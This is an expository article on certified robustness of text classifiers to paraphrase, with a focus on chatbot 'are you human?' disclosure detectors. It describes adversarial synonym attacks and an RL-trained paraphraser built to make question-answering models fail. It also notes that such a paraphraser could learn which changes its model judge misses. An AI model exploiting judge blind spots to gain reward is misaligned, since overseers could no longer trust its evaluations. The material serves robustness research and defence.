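# Certified robustness of text classifiers to paraphrase

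## What a robustness certificate for text proves

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and a change that ought not to matter, such as a typing error, a synonym or a different word order, can change the class a network assigns. One way to measure this weakness is to attack the network with altered inputs and count how often the class changes. Certified robustness is a stricter approach that requires a robustness certificate, which is a proof, exact or with a stated probability, that the classifier gives the same class to every input in a defined set.

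A paraphrase certificate would ideally cover exactly the rewordings that keep a sentence's meaning, but nobody can define that set in a form that a proof can use. Researchers instead certify robustness over an approximate set, defined by either a list of permitted word swaps or a region of embedding space. The certificate's value depends on how closely this set matches the rewordings that keep the meaning.

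A common test case comes from new laws that require a chatbot to disclose that it is not human when a user asks. Users can phrase that question in countless ways. In *NLP verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) study classifiers that detect it. They use R-U-A-Robot, a set of 6,800 English sentences. Of these, 2,720 call for disclosure, 3,400 do not, and 680 are unclear. They count the unclear ones as calling for disclosure, as a precaution.

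### The classifier and the claim about it

A classifier of this type has two parts. The encoder E is a large network, usually pretrained by someone else, that turns a sentence s into a vector (a list of numbers) called the sentence's embedding. The classifier head N is a much smaller network that turns the embedding into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The whole system computes N(E(s)).

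In many studies the proof covers only N, because the encoder is too big to verify. Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2023), in *ANTONIO*, put the basic version of the encoder BERT at around 110 million trainable parameters, while the best verifier they knew of could handle a few hundred thousand nodes. Verifiers may now handle larger networks, since Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list an image network with 138 million parameters among that year's problems. But the competition's sentence-classification benchmark, safeNLP, still leaves out the encoder. Its networks take embeddings of 30 numbers, pass them through one hidden layer of 128 units and have about 4,000 parameters each.

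The claim that a certificate establishes is easiest to state through its opposite. An adversarial example, as Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, define it, is an altered input that lies within a set distance of an original input and receives a class other than the original's true one. A certificate rules out every such input at once. For a region S of the embedding space and a class c, it has the form:

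*for every vector x in S, N assigns x to class c.*

The region contains infinitely many vectors, so no amount of testing could establish that N assigns class c to all of them. The proof applies to a sentence only if its embedding lies in the region. The person who writes the query chooses c. Every safeNLP query checks whether N classifies a whole box of vectors as positive, so a useless network that classified every input as positive would pass them all. Casadio and colleagues report verifiability, the share of proposed regions in which a verifier proves that every vector gets the designated class. This figure is hard to interpret without the network's ordinary accuracy.

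### How a verifier reaches its answer

In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) write a typical property of a network f as "for every x, if P(x) holds then Q(f(x)) holds", where P is a condition on the input and Q is a condition on the output. The verifier searches for an x that satisfies P but whose output f(x) violates Q.

The query describes a counterexample to the property. A safeNLP query amounts to "find a vector in this box that N does not classify as positive". SAT, for "satisfiable", means that a counterexample exists, so the property is false. UNSAT means that none exists, so the property holds.

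A verifier works largely with margins. A margin is the score of the designated class minus the score of a rival class. If the smallest margin in the region is above zero for every rival, the classifier assigns the designated class to every input in the region. A complete verifier determines exactly whether this condition holds. An incomplete verifier usually computes a lower bound on the smallest margin, which takes much less computation. If the smallest margin is 0.3, a lower bound of 0.1 proves that the region is robust, but a lower bound of −0.2 is too loose to show whether it is.

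*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calls a verifier sound if it never passes a network that violates the property, even if it raises false alarms, and complete if it raises no false alarms. An UNSAT result is a proof only if the verifier is sound, and some tools that report UNSAT are not. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, samples a network's outputs, searches near the extremes and reports UNSAT if the range it has found contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound, because the search may miss a violation.

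Probabilistic verifiers are slightly unsound by design. If an input is not robust, they withhold the certificate with at least a stated probability, such as 99.9%. This probability comes from the algorithm's random sampling, not from the choice of input. For text, these methods classify many randomly altered copies of a sentence and take a vote.

Complete verification is NP-complete, and the running time of known exact methods can increase very quickly as networks grow. A verifier that is complete in theory may therefore reach its time limit without returning an answer. safeNLP sets this limit at 20 seconds per region.

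A SAT answer is easy to check, because anyone can run the network on the counterexample. An UNSAT answer has no counterexample to run, so users have to trust the verifier or check a separate, more complicated proof. Even a correct proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, while the software that runs the network rounds its numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues cite Jia and Rinard, who gave an algorithm that finds inputs where rounding breaks a certificate proved over the real numbers. The competition's organisers had a similar problem with a reported counterexample that was so close to the boundary that rounding decided its class. In 2026 they required the input to satisfy the query exactly, and put counterexamples whose outputs satisfied it only to within 0.0001 in a separate category. These rounding problems affect the proof itself and are unrelated to paraphrase.

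### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack both estimate the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every permitted change. Certified accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and the verifier also certifies. It tends to be too low because a verifier can fail to certify a robust input. Accuracy under attack is the share that stays correct after a specific attack, and it tends to be too high because the attack can miss adversarial examples.

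Figures for two image classifiers in the 2026 competition report show how far certified accuracy may fall below true robust accuracy. The smaller network classifies 83.54% of ordinary test images correctly. Its certified accuracy against changes of at most 2/255 of the pixel range is 66.04%, and a further 6.58% of cases timed out after 1,000 seconds. Its true robust accuracy is therefore between 66.04% and 72.62%, depending on how many of the timed-out cases are robust. A wider version of the network has a lower certified accuracy, 60.28%, but 14.33% of its cases timed out, so its true figure is between 60.28% and 74.61%. Because the two ranges overlap, the wider network may be less robust or may only be harder to verify.

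Bounding robustness from both sides works only if the attack and the certificate cover the same set of inputs. For images they usually do. For text, an attack that swaps synonyms and a certificate for a box of vectors cover different inputs, so a sentence classifier can score high on one and low on the other without contradiction.

### Why a sentence is harder than a picture

In *TSS* (2021), Li, Weber and colleagues certified image classifiers against meaningful changes such as rotation, blur and changes in brightness. Rotating a picture alters many pixels, so the result is far from the original by any pixel-by-pixel measure, but a single number, the angle, describes the whole change. If φ(x, α) is the picture x rotated by α degrees and h is the classifier, the certificate has the form h(x) = h(φ(x, α)) for every angle α in a chosen range. Angles are continuous and can't all be tested, so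 the method samples some and bounds the error in between. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it reached 30.4% certified accuracy for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way.

That percentage is modest, but there is little doubt about its meaning. Anyone can confirm that a tilted photograph of a car still shows a car, so the set of images the proof covers is very nearly the set people care about.

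Sentences are discrete, so no continuous parameter, such as an angle, connects a sentence to its paraphrase. Casadio and colleagues give "Will I be contagious for long?" as a machine-generated paraphrase of "How long will I be contagious?", and there is no halfway sentence between the two. Verifiers built for continuous sets therefore work in the embedding space. The simplest set to use is an epsilon-cube, a box that extends a distance epsilon either side of one sentence's embedding in every dimension. *ANTONIO* describes boxes and balls of this type as "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless". Those small enough to verify are very unlikely to contain the embedding of any sentence that the researchers had not already seen.

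The embedding gap underlies that verdict. It is the mismatch between a region's geometry and the meanings of the sentences whose embeddings fall in it. Casadio and colleagues use the term in two senses. In the mathematical sense, the encoder has no inverse because most vectors are not the embedding of any sentence. In the linguistic sense, the encoder may put sentences with different meanings close together.

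Cordeiro and colleagues describe a general gap in neural network verification between the inputs a proof covers and the inputs that can occur. For example, an input might have only two possible values, "Yes" or "No", stored as 0.0 or 1.0. To reduce computation, engineers let it take any value from 0 to 1, so the proof must also cover values like 0.97, which is neither answer. These extra points do no harm if verification succeeds, but they can if it fails, because the counterexample the solver found (a SAT result) may be a vector that no sentence produces. A failed verification is therefore weak evidence that any actual sentence would fool the classifier.

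The linguistic gap is more troublesome because it affects regions that pass. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) gives indirect evidence that closeness between embeddings can be a poor guide to meaning. In a pilot on 48 sentences, cosine similarity, a standard measure of how close two embeddings are, was between 0.68 and 0.71 both for propositions that a sentence contains and for propositions that it does not. The pilot did not test paraphrase, so it should not carry much weight here.

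It is possible to locate where the gap enters the argument. Cordeiro and colleagues break a proof about a whole system into steps. One step proves a property of the network. A further step has to prove that any network with that property makes the larger system, encoder included, behave as its users want. For a region S around a sentence s of class c, that further step would require two facts:

- every meaning-preserving paraphrase of s has its embedding inside S;
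- every sentence whose embedding lies inside S belongs to class c.

A verifier that receives only N and S can check neither, because both are facts about language and the encoder. At present, we can only test them by generating sentences and seeing where the encoder maps those sentences.

### A rewording that drops the question

Casadio and colleagues show how the condition on class can fail with a sentence from the robot-identity data: "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" Suppose a researcher draws a region around the embeddings of this sentence and others like it, and a verifier returns UNSAT. The head N then provably classifies every vector in the region as a question about whether the speaker is human.

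Vicuna, an open-source chatbot model, rephrased the same sentence as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" This version still asks about enjoying conversation but no longer asks about being human, so its correct class is negative. If its embedding lies inside the region, however, the certificate guarantees that the classifier will wrongly label it an identity question.

Vicuna did write the sentence, but Casadio and colleagues only suppose that its embedding falls inside the region. This is plausible because each region in safeNLP is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the altered versions of a sentence, including Vicuna's rephrasings. A faulty rephrasing therefore lies inside the box unless someone removes it before drawing the box. When one is left in, the error comes from the paraphrase generator. If a sentence that wasn't used to draw the box falls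 inside it but has the wrong meaning, the error comes from the encoder or the looseness of the box.

### Four cases

A rewording can keep or change the original meaning, and its embedding can fall inside or outside the verified region. The table shows what a sound proof for class c implies in each case, where "changed" means changed enough that a different class is correct.

| | Inside the region | Outside the region |
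|---|---|---|
| **Meaning kept** | The classifier provably answers c, and c is right. | A missed paraphrase. There is no guarantee, and the classifier may be right or wrong. |
| **Meaning changed** | A false inclusion. The classifier provably answers c, and c is wrong. | There is no guarantee, and a guarantee of c would be unwelcome. The classifier may be right or wrong. |

A rewording can change a sentence's meaning without changing its correct class. Casadio and colleagues also list "How many years will I be contagious?" as a rewording of "How long will I be contagious?" These are different questions, but a classifier that only separates medical queries from other text should put both in the same class. The region can therefore include the rewording without making the certificate wrong.

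Missed paraphrases and false inclusions have different consequences, which is a good reason to count them separately. In the chatbot case, a false inclusion means the bot discloses that it is a machine when nobody asked. A missed paraphrase means a user may ask sincerely and get no disclosure, which is the failure the law addresses. Larger regions would reduce missed paraphrases but tend to increase false inclusions.

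A false inclusion does not refute the proof, which establishes that N gives class c to every vector in the region, including the vector of the offending sentence. A false inclusion is easily confused with the counterexample in a SAT answer, which is a vector in the region that N puts in some other class. Finding such a counterexample after an UNSAT answer would refute the proof and point to rounding or a bug in the verifier. SoundnessBench, a benchmark in the 2026 competition, is meant to catch such bugs. Its designers plant counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding and check whether any verifier still answers UNSAT.

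The falsifying sentence refutes the claim that the region represents a meaning. Retraining the head cannot make that claim true. If N learned to classify the Vicuna sentence correctly, the region would contain a vector classified as the other class, and the same query would return SAT. The researcher has to redraw the region to exclude the sentence or change the encoder so that it maps the sentence outside the region.

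## How meaning-preserving and meaning-changing paraphrases are made and checked

Testing whether a region matches a meaning requires rewordings. They are easy to generate, but it is hard to decide which ones keep the meaning, and mistakes in that decision affect every figure computed from them. For instance, if a rewording that changes the meaning is counted as a paraphrase, a region that correctly excludes it will appear to be missing a paraphrase.

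### One question, reworded by each method

The table applies the main methods, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, to "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", a question from the robot-identity data. The tense change and the negation are examples from Casadio and colleagues. The other rewordings are illustrations of each method, not recorded output.

| Method | Reworded question | Still calls for disclosure? |
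|---|---|---|
| Character rule (deletion) | Can u tell me if you are a chabot? | Yes |
| Word rule (tense) | Can u tell me if you were a chatbot? | Probably |
| Word rule (negation) | Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot? | Yes |
| Synonym substitution | Can u tell me if you are a chatterbox? | No |
| Replacement rule | Can u tell me whether you are a chatbot? | Yes |
| Controlled syntax | If you are a chatbot, can u tell me? | Yes |
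| Counterfactual edit | Can u tell me if Alexa is a chatbot? | No |
| Language model | Am I talking to a machine? | Yes |

Character rules imitate typing errors. Casadio and colleagues insert, delete, swap or repeat a letter, or replace it with its neighbour on the keyboard. They change only words of three or more letters and leave the first and last letters alone, so a reader can usually recover the word. Their word rules delete or repeat a word, swap neighbouring words, negate a verb, or change its tense or number.

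Both sets of rules follow *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021). That study applied the character rules to every test sentence without further checks, but it monitored and filtered the output of deletion, negation and synonym replacement because these can change the meaning. In Casadio and colleagues' example, random deletion removes "me" from the chatbot question without changing its meaning, but the same rule could remove "chatbot", which would change it.

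Synonym substitution is usually part of an attack. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, examine two such attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which replace words with near neighbours until the classifier changes its prediction. The neighbours come from word embeddings adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. A loose threshold for how near a neighbour must be admits poor substitutes such as "chatterbox". Certificates against word substitution rely on similar lists, so they have the same problem.

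Whole-sentence methods can change more of the wording. Back-translation translates a sentence into another language and back, which tends to change how it is worded. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP models*, instead collect meaning-preserving changes that alter a model's prediction, then generalise them into simple replacement rules that work on many inputs. In their user studies, these rules caused four times as many mistakes as the bugs that human experts had found. It is also easier for a person to review one rule than the thousands of rewordings it produces.

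The network in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) takes a sentence and a target grammatical structure, such as a parse tree, and generates a paraphrase with that structure. In automated and human evaluations, its paraphrases were no worse in quality than those from uncontrolled paraphrasers. Even a faithful change of structure can shift the meaning slightly. Although the difference doesn't matter for a disclosure classifier, only a chatbot would need to answer "If you are a chatbot, can u tell me?", whereas a human would also need to answer the original question.

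### Generators that may change the meaning

Polyjuice, which Wu and colleagues released in 2021, generates counterfactuals. These are edited sentences that may differ from the original in meaning, and often in class. Wu and colleagues built it by fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model, on pairs of original and edited sentences. The user picks a type of edit and can blank out the words to replace. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) uses eight types, including negation, changed quantifiers, insertion, deletion and shuffling.

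None of these settings determines the class of the output, so people still have to label it, as *AutoCAD* (2022) points out. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) also reports leftover placeholder words in some sentences.

This makes Polyjuice an awkward source of meaning-preserving paraphrases. Casadio and colleagues use it in their earlier experiments to draw regions around medical queries, assuming that every edited sentence keeps its class. They later acknowledge that this assumption may fail, and for their case studies they instead prompt Vicuna to rephrase each sentence five times.

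Vicuna writes more varied and fluent sentences, but it makes mistakes that word-level rules would not. It turned "What are your chances of dying in your sleep?" into a question about "kicking the bucket while snoozing". Asked to rephrase a question about headaches from not eating enough, it added low blood sugar, which the user had not mentioned. It rewrote "Where did my period go??" as "I seem to have misplaced my period" and "Hair loss!" as "Baldness is upon thee!" A grammar checker would miss all of these mistakes because the sentences are grammatical.

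### A paraphraser trained to expose failures

A model that is only prompted to paraphrase won't necessarily find the rewordings that cause errors. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to find them. It targets question-answering models, not classifiers, and counts a failure when the target answers a factual question correctly in its original form but wrongly after a paraphrase with the same meaning.

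The paraphraser starts as Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model with about three billion parameters. For each question it generates a group of paraphrases, and training reinforces those that score above the rest of the group. Three quantities make up the score:

- C is 1 if a second language model, DeepSeek-V3, judges that the paraphrase keeps the meaning, and 0 otherwise.
- D is higher the less a paraphrase resembles the other accepted paraphrases in its group.
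- H is 0 if the target model's answer to the paraphrase is right, 1 if it is a near match, and 2 if it is wrong.

Training has two stages, with these rewards whenever C = 1:

*Stage one: R = C + D*

*Stage two: R = C + D + H if H > 0, and R = 0 if H = 0*

The total reward is zero whenever C = 0. Stage one is needed because an untrained paraphraser changes the meaning so often that it would rarely receive any reward in stage two. On TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, the untrained model kept the meaning in 64.68% of cases, according to the judge. This rose to 80.37% after stage one and 87.46% after the full training.

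Yu and colleagues then counted failures among the questions that each target model had originally answered correctly. With one paraphrase per question, Qwen2.5-3B failed on 47.97% of these TruthfulQA questions. With five, it failed on at least one paraphrase for 86.99% of them. GPT-5 failed on 6.20% with one paraphrase and 14.57% with five. The models generate their answers without random sampling, so a changed answer comes from the changed wording.

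The training mostly brings a small model up to the level of a much larger one. With Qwen2.5-7B as the target, DeepSeek-V3 produced failures on 50.77% of questions using only a prompt, compared with 45.51% for the trained paraphraser. Over five attempts, the trained paraphraser was slightly ahead, at 85.76% compared with 84.52% for DeepSeek-V3.

In these experiments, Qwen3-8B kept the meaning 98.71% of the time, the highest rate of any paraphraser compared, but largely by writing near copies. Its average diversity score was 0.48, against 0.93 for the trained paraphraser. Near copies probably have embeddings close to the original's, so testing a region only on them would overstate its coverage.

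The paraphrases are also useful for training. Fine-tuning on them made Qwen3-8B more consistent without teaching it more facts. The share of SimpleQuestions items for which it answered every accepted paraphrase correctly rose from 6.08% to 16.93%, while the share for which it answered at least one correctly fell from 38.33% to 35.44%.

### Keeping the meaning and keeping the class

Negation often changes a sentence's meaning but not its class, like the switch from "how long" to "how many years" in the question about being contagious. A user who writes "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" still wants to know whether they are talking to a chatbot, and the bot should still disclose that it is one. Casadio and colleagues therefore keep negation among their rules for the robot-identity data. They drop it for medical queries, where it would turn "pain when straightening knee" into "no pain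 when straightening knee". Someone with no pain may not be asking a medical question, so the correct label becomes unclear. They also drop changes of tense and number for medical queries, because many of these are fragments without a verb.

The correct class can also change while the meaning stays the same. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct class.

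Small edits cause most of the problems in practice. For example, one question in the robot-identity data is whether a computer's having feelings would "make you a computer or an actual human". A rewording changes this to "make it a machine or a person", which shifts the question from the chatbot to computers in general. Both of Casadio and colleagues' annotators rated the two as close in meaning, but both also said that the rewording no longer belonged to the right class.

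How strictly paraphrases need to be checked depends on the classes. Casadio and colleagues merge all medical queries into one class, so the low blood sugar that Vicuna invented doesn't change the correct label. The original dataset also grades queries by risk, and an invented symptom could change the correct grade. A set of paraphrases that is valid for one classifier may therefore be invalid for another with different classes.

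### What automatic checks miss

The most common automatic check compares embeddings. If v and w are the embeddings of the original and the rewording, their cosine similarity is

*cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖),*

which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Casadio and colleagues discard rewordings that score 0.6 or less.

This filter rarely removes negated questions. Six rules, one of which adds negation, produced 17,340 word-level rewordings of the positive robot-identity questions, so about 2,890 should be negations. With the smallest encoder, the filter removed only 131 of the 17,340. Even if all 131 were negations, at least 95% of the negated questions passed. This does little harm here, because the negated questions still call for disclosure, but it would matter in a task where negation changes the class.

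The share of rewordings that the filter keeps also depends on the encoder. Of the same 12,223 Vicuna rewordings of positive questions, it kept 67% with the smallest encoder and 82% with the largest. On negative sentences it kept only about 12.5% of word-level changes with any encoder, although the rules were much the same, and meaning seems unlikely to explain that.

Filtering paraphrases by cosine similarity is also partly circular when the same encoder defines the embedding region being tested. If the encoder places a valid paraphrase far from the original, the filter may discard it as dissimilar, even though a coverage test should find such missed paraphrases. The filter also keeps a question with a different meaning if the encoder places it close to the original. Filtering with a different encoder would help only if the two encoders make different mistakes.

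ROUGE-N measures shared wording instead. It counts the runs of N consecutive words that two sentences have in common, then divides by the number of runs in the rewording (precision) or in the original (recall). Adding "not" to the nine-word chatbot question gives ten words, nine of them shared, for a ROUGE-1 precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1. "Am I talking to a machine?" shares only the word "a" with the original, so its precision is 1/6 and its recall 1/9. ROUGE-1 therefore scores the negation far higher than the paraphrase that keeps the meaning.

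Casadio and colleagues accordingly use ROUGE-N to describe Vicuna's rewordings, and do not treat a low score as a sign of a bad one. They also apply it to parts of speech, to measure shared grammar. Overlap was higher in grammar than in words. They connect this with rewordings like "kicking the bucket while snoozing", where each phrase is a plausible substitute but the whole sentence sounds wrong.

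Entailment models, which predict whether one sentence implies another, come closer to testing meaning. Two statements that imply each other mean the same thing, so a paraphrase can be checked by running the model in both directions. This works less naturally for questions, which are neither true nor false. It can also be too strict for classification, since changing "good" to "best" can alter what a sentence entails while leaving a film review positive.

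Entailment models are an unreliable way to decide which rewordings are valid, because they are also neural text classifiers and have the weaknesses that certification is meant to address. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, TextFooler changed entailment models' answers in about 95% of attempts. Many of those rewordings were poor, but even under much stricter checks the attack succeeded 7.2% of the time on one entailment dataset and 14.8% on another.

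### Stricter checks on synonym attacks

An attack keeps rewordings that change the classifier's answer, so it favours those that also change the correct answer. If a swap turns a positive review into a negative one, for example, the classifier should change its answer, but the attack counts the change as a success.

Morris and colleagues measured how well two synonym attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, preserved meaning. They asked people to rate whether each change preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed an average of 4 as the pass mark. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. In one example, TextFooler changed a film's description from a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

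The wording of the survey question matters. Earlier studies often asked only whether two texts were "similar", and Morris and colleagues argue that people may say yes simply because most of the words are the same.

They then built TFAdjusted, which searches in the same way as TextFooler but accepts fewer changes. It includes a grammar checker, and it requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between whole sentences. Surveys of human judges set both thresholds. (The second is far above the 0.6 in Casadio and colleagues' filter, although the encoders differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable.)

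| Dataset | TextFooler success | TFAdjusted success | Meaning rating, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 → 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 → 3.94 |
| Movie Review sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 → 4.18 |

From the 9,595 training sentences in the Movie Review set, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and TFAdjusted produced 825. TFAdjusted's examples may include some that TextFooler never found, because Morris and colleagues ran the attack again under the new limits instead of filtering the old examples. The ratio of the two counts, about 11%, therefore doesn't measure the share of TextFooler's published examples that were sound.

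The drop probably also overstates how many of the old examples were bad, because a threshold strict enough to exclude most bad swaps will exclude some good ones too. The limit on word similarity had the largest effect. Without it, TFAdjusted's success rate on Movie Review sentences rose from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the limit on sentence similarity instead raised it to 28.7%, and removing the grammar check made almost no difference.

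The high success rates of attacks such as GeneticAttack and TextFooler depended on loose definitions of a synonym. GeneticAttack's search was slightly better than TextFooler's when both were held to the same limits, although TextFooler's published results had looked stronger. Accuracy under attack therefore means little unless the reader knows which rewordings the attack was allowed to use.

### What human judges found

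Casadio and colleagues had two people annotate 290 pairs of original and altered sentences. The alterations came from character rules, word rules and Vicuna, but not Polyjuice, so the study gives no error rate for the Polyjuice rewordings used for the earlier medical regions. The annotators rated grammar and similarity of meaning, and decided whether the original label still applied to the altered sentence. The table gives each annotator's answers on the label.

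| Rewordings | Label correct | Label incorrect | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot identity, rules | 88% / 85% | 1% / 5% | 11% / 10% |
| Robot identity, Vicuna | 78% / 70% | 20% / 24% | 2% / 6% |
| Medical, rules | 90% / 97.5% | 0% / 0% | 10% / 2.5% |
| Medical, Vicuna | 88% / 74% | 4% / 0% | 8% / 26% |

Roughly one in five Vicuna rewordings of the robot-identity questions had the wrong class. That estimate comes from only 50 rewordings, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 33%. Rule-based rewordings had the wrong class much less often, but they are also much less like the paraphrases people write.

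An error rate of one in five can put a wrongly classed rewording in a large share of the regions. If errors were independent, a sentence with five Vicuna rewordings would have about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of having at least one with the wrong class, and a box drawn around all five would include it. Errors probably cluster on difficult sentences, which would make the real share of affected boxes lower, and filtering may remove some errors.

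The annotators' intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.29 for labels and 0.43 for grammar, both of which Casadio and colleagues call below satisfactory. Agreement on meaning was moderate. Agreement on grammar was low because one annotator counted spelling mistakes as errors and the other did not. Casadio and colleagues attribute the low agreement on labels to the robot-identity data, where it is often unclear whether a question calls for disclosure. The statistic may also understate agreement, because it tends to be low when nearly all the answers are the same.

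Human judgement is still the best check available. But when two careful readers disagree about whether a question calls for disclosure, the set of correct paraphrases has no clear boundary, so a falsification rate will depend partly on whose labels the researcher uses.

### Language models as judges

People can't read every paraphrase in a large test, so researchers increasingly use a language model to judge whether each one keeps the original meaning. Yu and colleagues tell their model to reject a paraphrase that adds information, changes a key fact or asks a different question, and to accept changes in style and word order. To test this judge, they had two other models check the paraphrases from TruthfulQA and people check a sample of them.

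DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87.46% of the paraphrases, Qwen3-235B 85.82% and Kimi-K2 83.72%. The human sample covered 100 questions with five paraphrases each, and at least three graduate students judged each pair of question and paraphrase. By majority vote, they accepted 83% on the measure that uses one paraphrase per question. The sample is small enough that the difference between the human and DeepSeek-V3 acceptance rates could be due to chance.

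But similar totals are weak evidence that a judge is good. Two judges who accept 87% and 83% of the same pairs could disagree on 30% of them if each rejected only pairs that the other accepted. A validity check therefore needs to measure agreement on individual pairs.

The same judge also controls the reward in training. The paraphraser gets no reward unless DeepSeek-V3 accepts its output and, in stage two, the target gets the answer wrong. A paraphrase that changes the question in a way DeepSeek-V3 misses can easily meet both conditions. The synonym attacks have the same bias, but here the paraphraser can learn which changes the judge misses. DeepSeek-V3's own paraphrases have a different advantage, since the model was judging its own output when it accepted 96.41% of them.

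Suppose the judge wrongly accepted 4 paraphrases in every 100, and each produced a wrong answer. These errors would account for 4 of the 6.2 percentage points in GPT-5's failure rate, so most of that rate could be due to bad paraphrases, but they would account for only 4 of Qwen2.5-3B's 48 points. GPT-5's low rate also suggests that bad paraphrases are not the main cause of the smaller models' failures. If the paraphraser often changed the question in a way that changed the answer, GPT-5 should have failed more often too.

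Factual questions are also easier for a judge than the robot-identity data, because they have a reference answer and a paraphrase that changes it is clearly wrong. Whether a question calls for disclosure is a matter of interpretation, as the human annotators found, so a model that does well on TruthfulQA may do worse on the robot-identity data. Before relying on a model judge for a safety classifier, a researcher would need to compare its judgments with people's, pair by pair, on that classifier's own labels.

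## Certifying against every allowed word substitution

The easiest set of rewordings to define is a substitution set, which lists the words allowed at each position in a sentence. A ten-word sentence with five choices at each position (the original word and four substitutes) has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 versions. A computer could classify all of them, but longer texts have too many versions to check. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports that the median film review in the IMDB dataset has 10³¹ permitted versions, and the review with the most has 10²⁷¹.

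A certificate has to cover all of these versions without running the classifier on each one. Interval bound propagation, a technique first used on image classifiers, makes this possible.

### Interval bound propagation

The method replaces each number inside the network with a range that is certain to contain it for every permitted sentence. It starts from the word vectors. If S(i) is the list for position i and φ(w) is the vector of word w, then coordinate j at position i has the limits

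*l = the smallest φ(w)ⱼ and u = the largest φ(w)ⱼ, over every word w in S(i).*

These limits form a box around the vectors of the permitted words. Each layer of the network then uses the ranges of its inputs to compute ranges for its outputs.

An affine layer computes weighted sums of the form z = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b. If the weight aₖ is positive, the term aₖxₖ is largest when xₖ is at its upper limit uₖ. If aₖ is negative, the term is largest when xₖ is at its lower limit lₖ. Picking the better limit for every term gives the upper limit of z:

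*u(z) = b + (the sum of aₖuₖ over positive weights) + (the sum of aₖlₖ over negative weights).*

Swapping uₖ and lₖ gives the lower limit. The usual next step is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. Its output never falls as its input rises, so a range from l to u becomes a range from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u).

Suppose a classifier gives two-word sentences the score ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 1 and labels them positive when the score is above zero. Depending on which allowed words are used, x₁ is 0.6 or 1.0 and x₂ is 0.5 or 0.8. The sum then lies in [1.1, 1.8], the ReLU leaves this range unchanged, and subtracting 1 gives [0.1, 0.8]. The lower limit is above zero, so one calculation certifies all four sentences as positive. Their actual scores are 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, so the range happens to be exact. For a ten-word sentence with five choices per word, the method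 would add ten ranges instead of classifying 9,765,625 sentences.

The ranges are usually too wide because the method ignores how the numbers depend on each other. For example, x − x is always 0, but if x lies in [0.6, 1.0], the interval rule treats the two copies of x as independent and gives [−0.4, 0.4]. The same happens in a network when two neurons depend on the same word and a later neuron subtracts one from the other. A classifier with the score x − x + 0.1 always outputs "positive", but the method can't certify this because the interval it computes, [−0.3, 0.5], includes negative scores.

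The boxes also loosen the bounds because they contain vectors that don't belong to any allowed word. A box around (0, 1) and (1, 0) also contains (1, 1), so the proof has to cover that point. Both problems can only widen the final range, so a lower limit above zero still proves that no allowed substitution changes the prediction.

### Training a classifier to have tight bounds

Jia and colleagues adapted their substitution sets from GeneticAttack, a synonym attack. A word's candidates are its eight nearest neighbours, within a set distance, in a space of word vectors that keeps antonyms apart. A language model then filters out candidates that make the surrounding text much less likely. GeneticAttack applies these checks to the text as altered so far, so one swap can change which others are allowed. Jia and colleagues compute every list from the original text, so the choice at one position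 doesn't affect the choices elsewhere, and one box per word can represent the whole set.

A simpler defence would treat neighbouring words as a single symbol, so that no swap could change the answer. This would also merge words with opposite meanings, because each neighbour has neighbours of its own. When Jia and colleagues followed these links through a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 of them ended up in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

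They therefore kept the words separate and trained the classifier to have tight bounds, by minimising

*(1 − κ) × (ordinary loss) + κ × (upper bound on the worst-case loss).*

The loss measures how wrong the classifier's output is, and κ sets the weight given to robustness. The boxes start at zero width and grow to full size during training. The network also learns to transform the word vectors before the method draws the boxes, so that the boxes fit the permitted words more closely. Without this step, no convolutional network (a type that combines neighbouring words) got above 52.2% certified accuracy on the development data.

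The table compares certified accuracy with accuracy under GeneticAttack's search. An LSTM is a network that processes words in order. The SNLI task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, and only words in the second sentence may be substituted.

| Classifier | Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
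| IMDB, convolutional | Random swaps added to the data | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| IMDB, convolutional | Interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |
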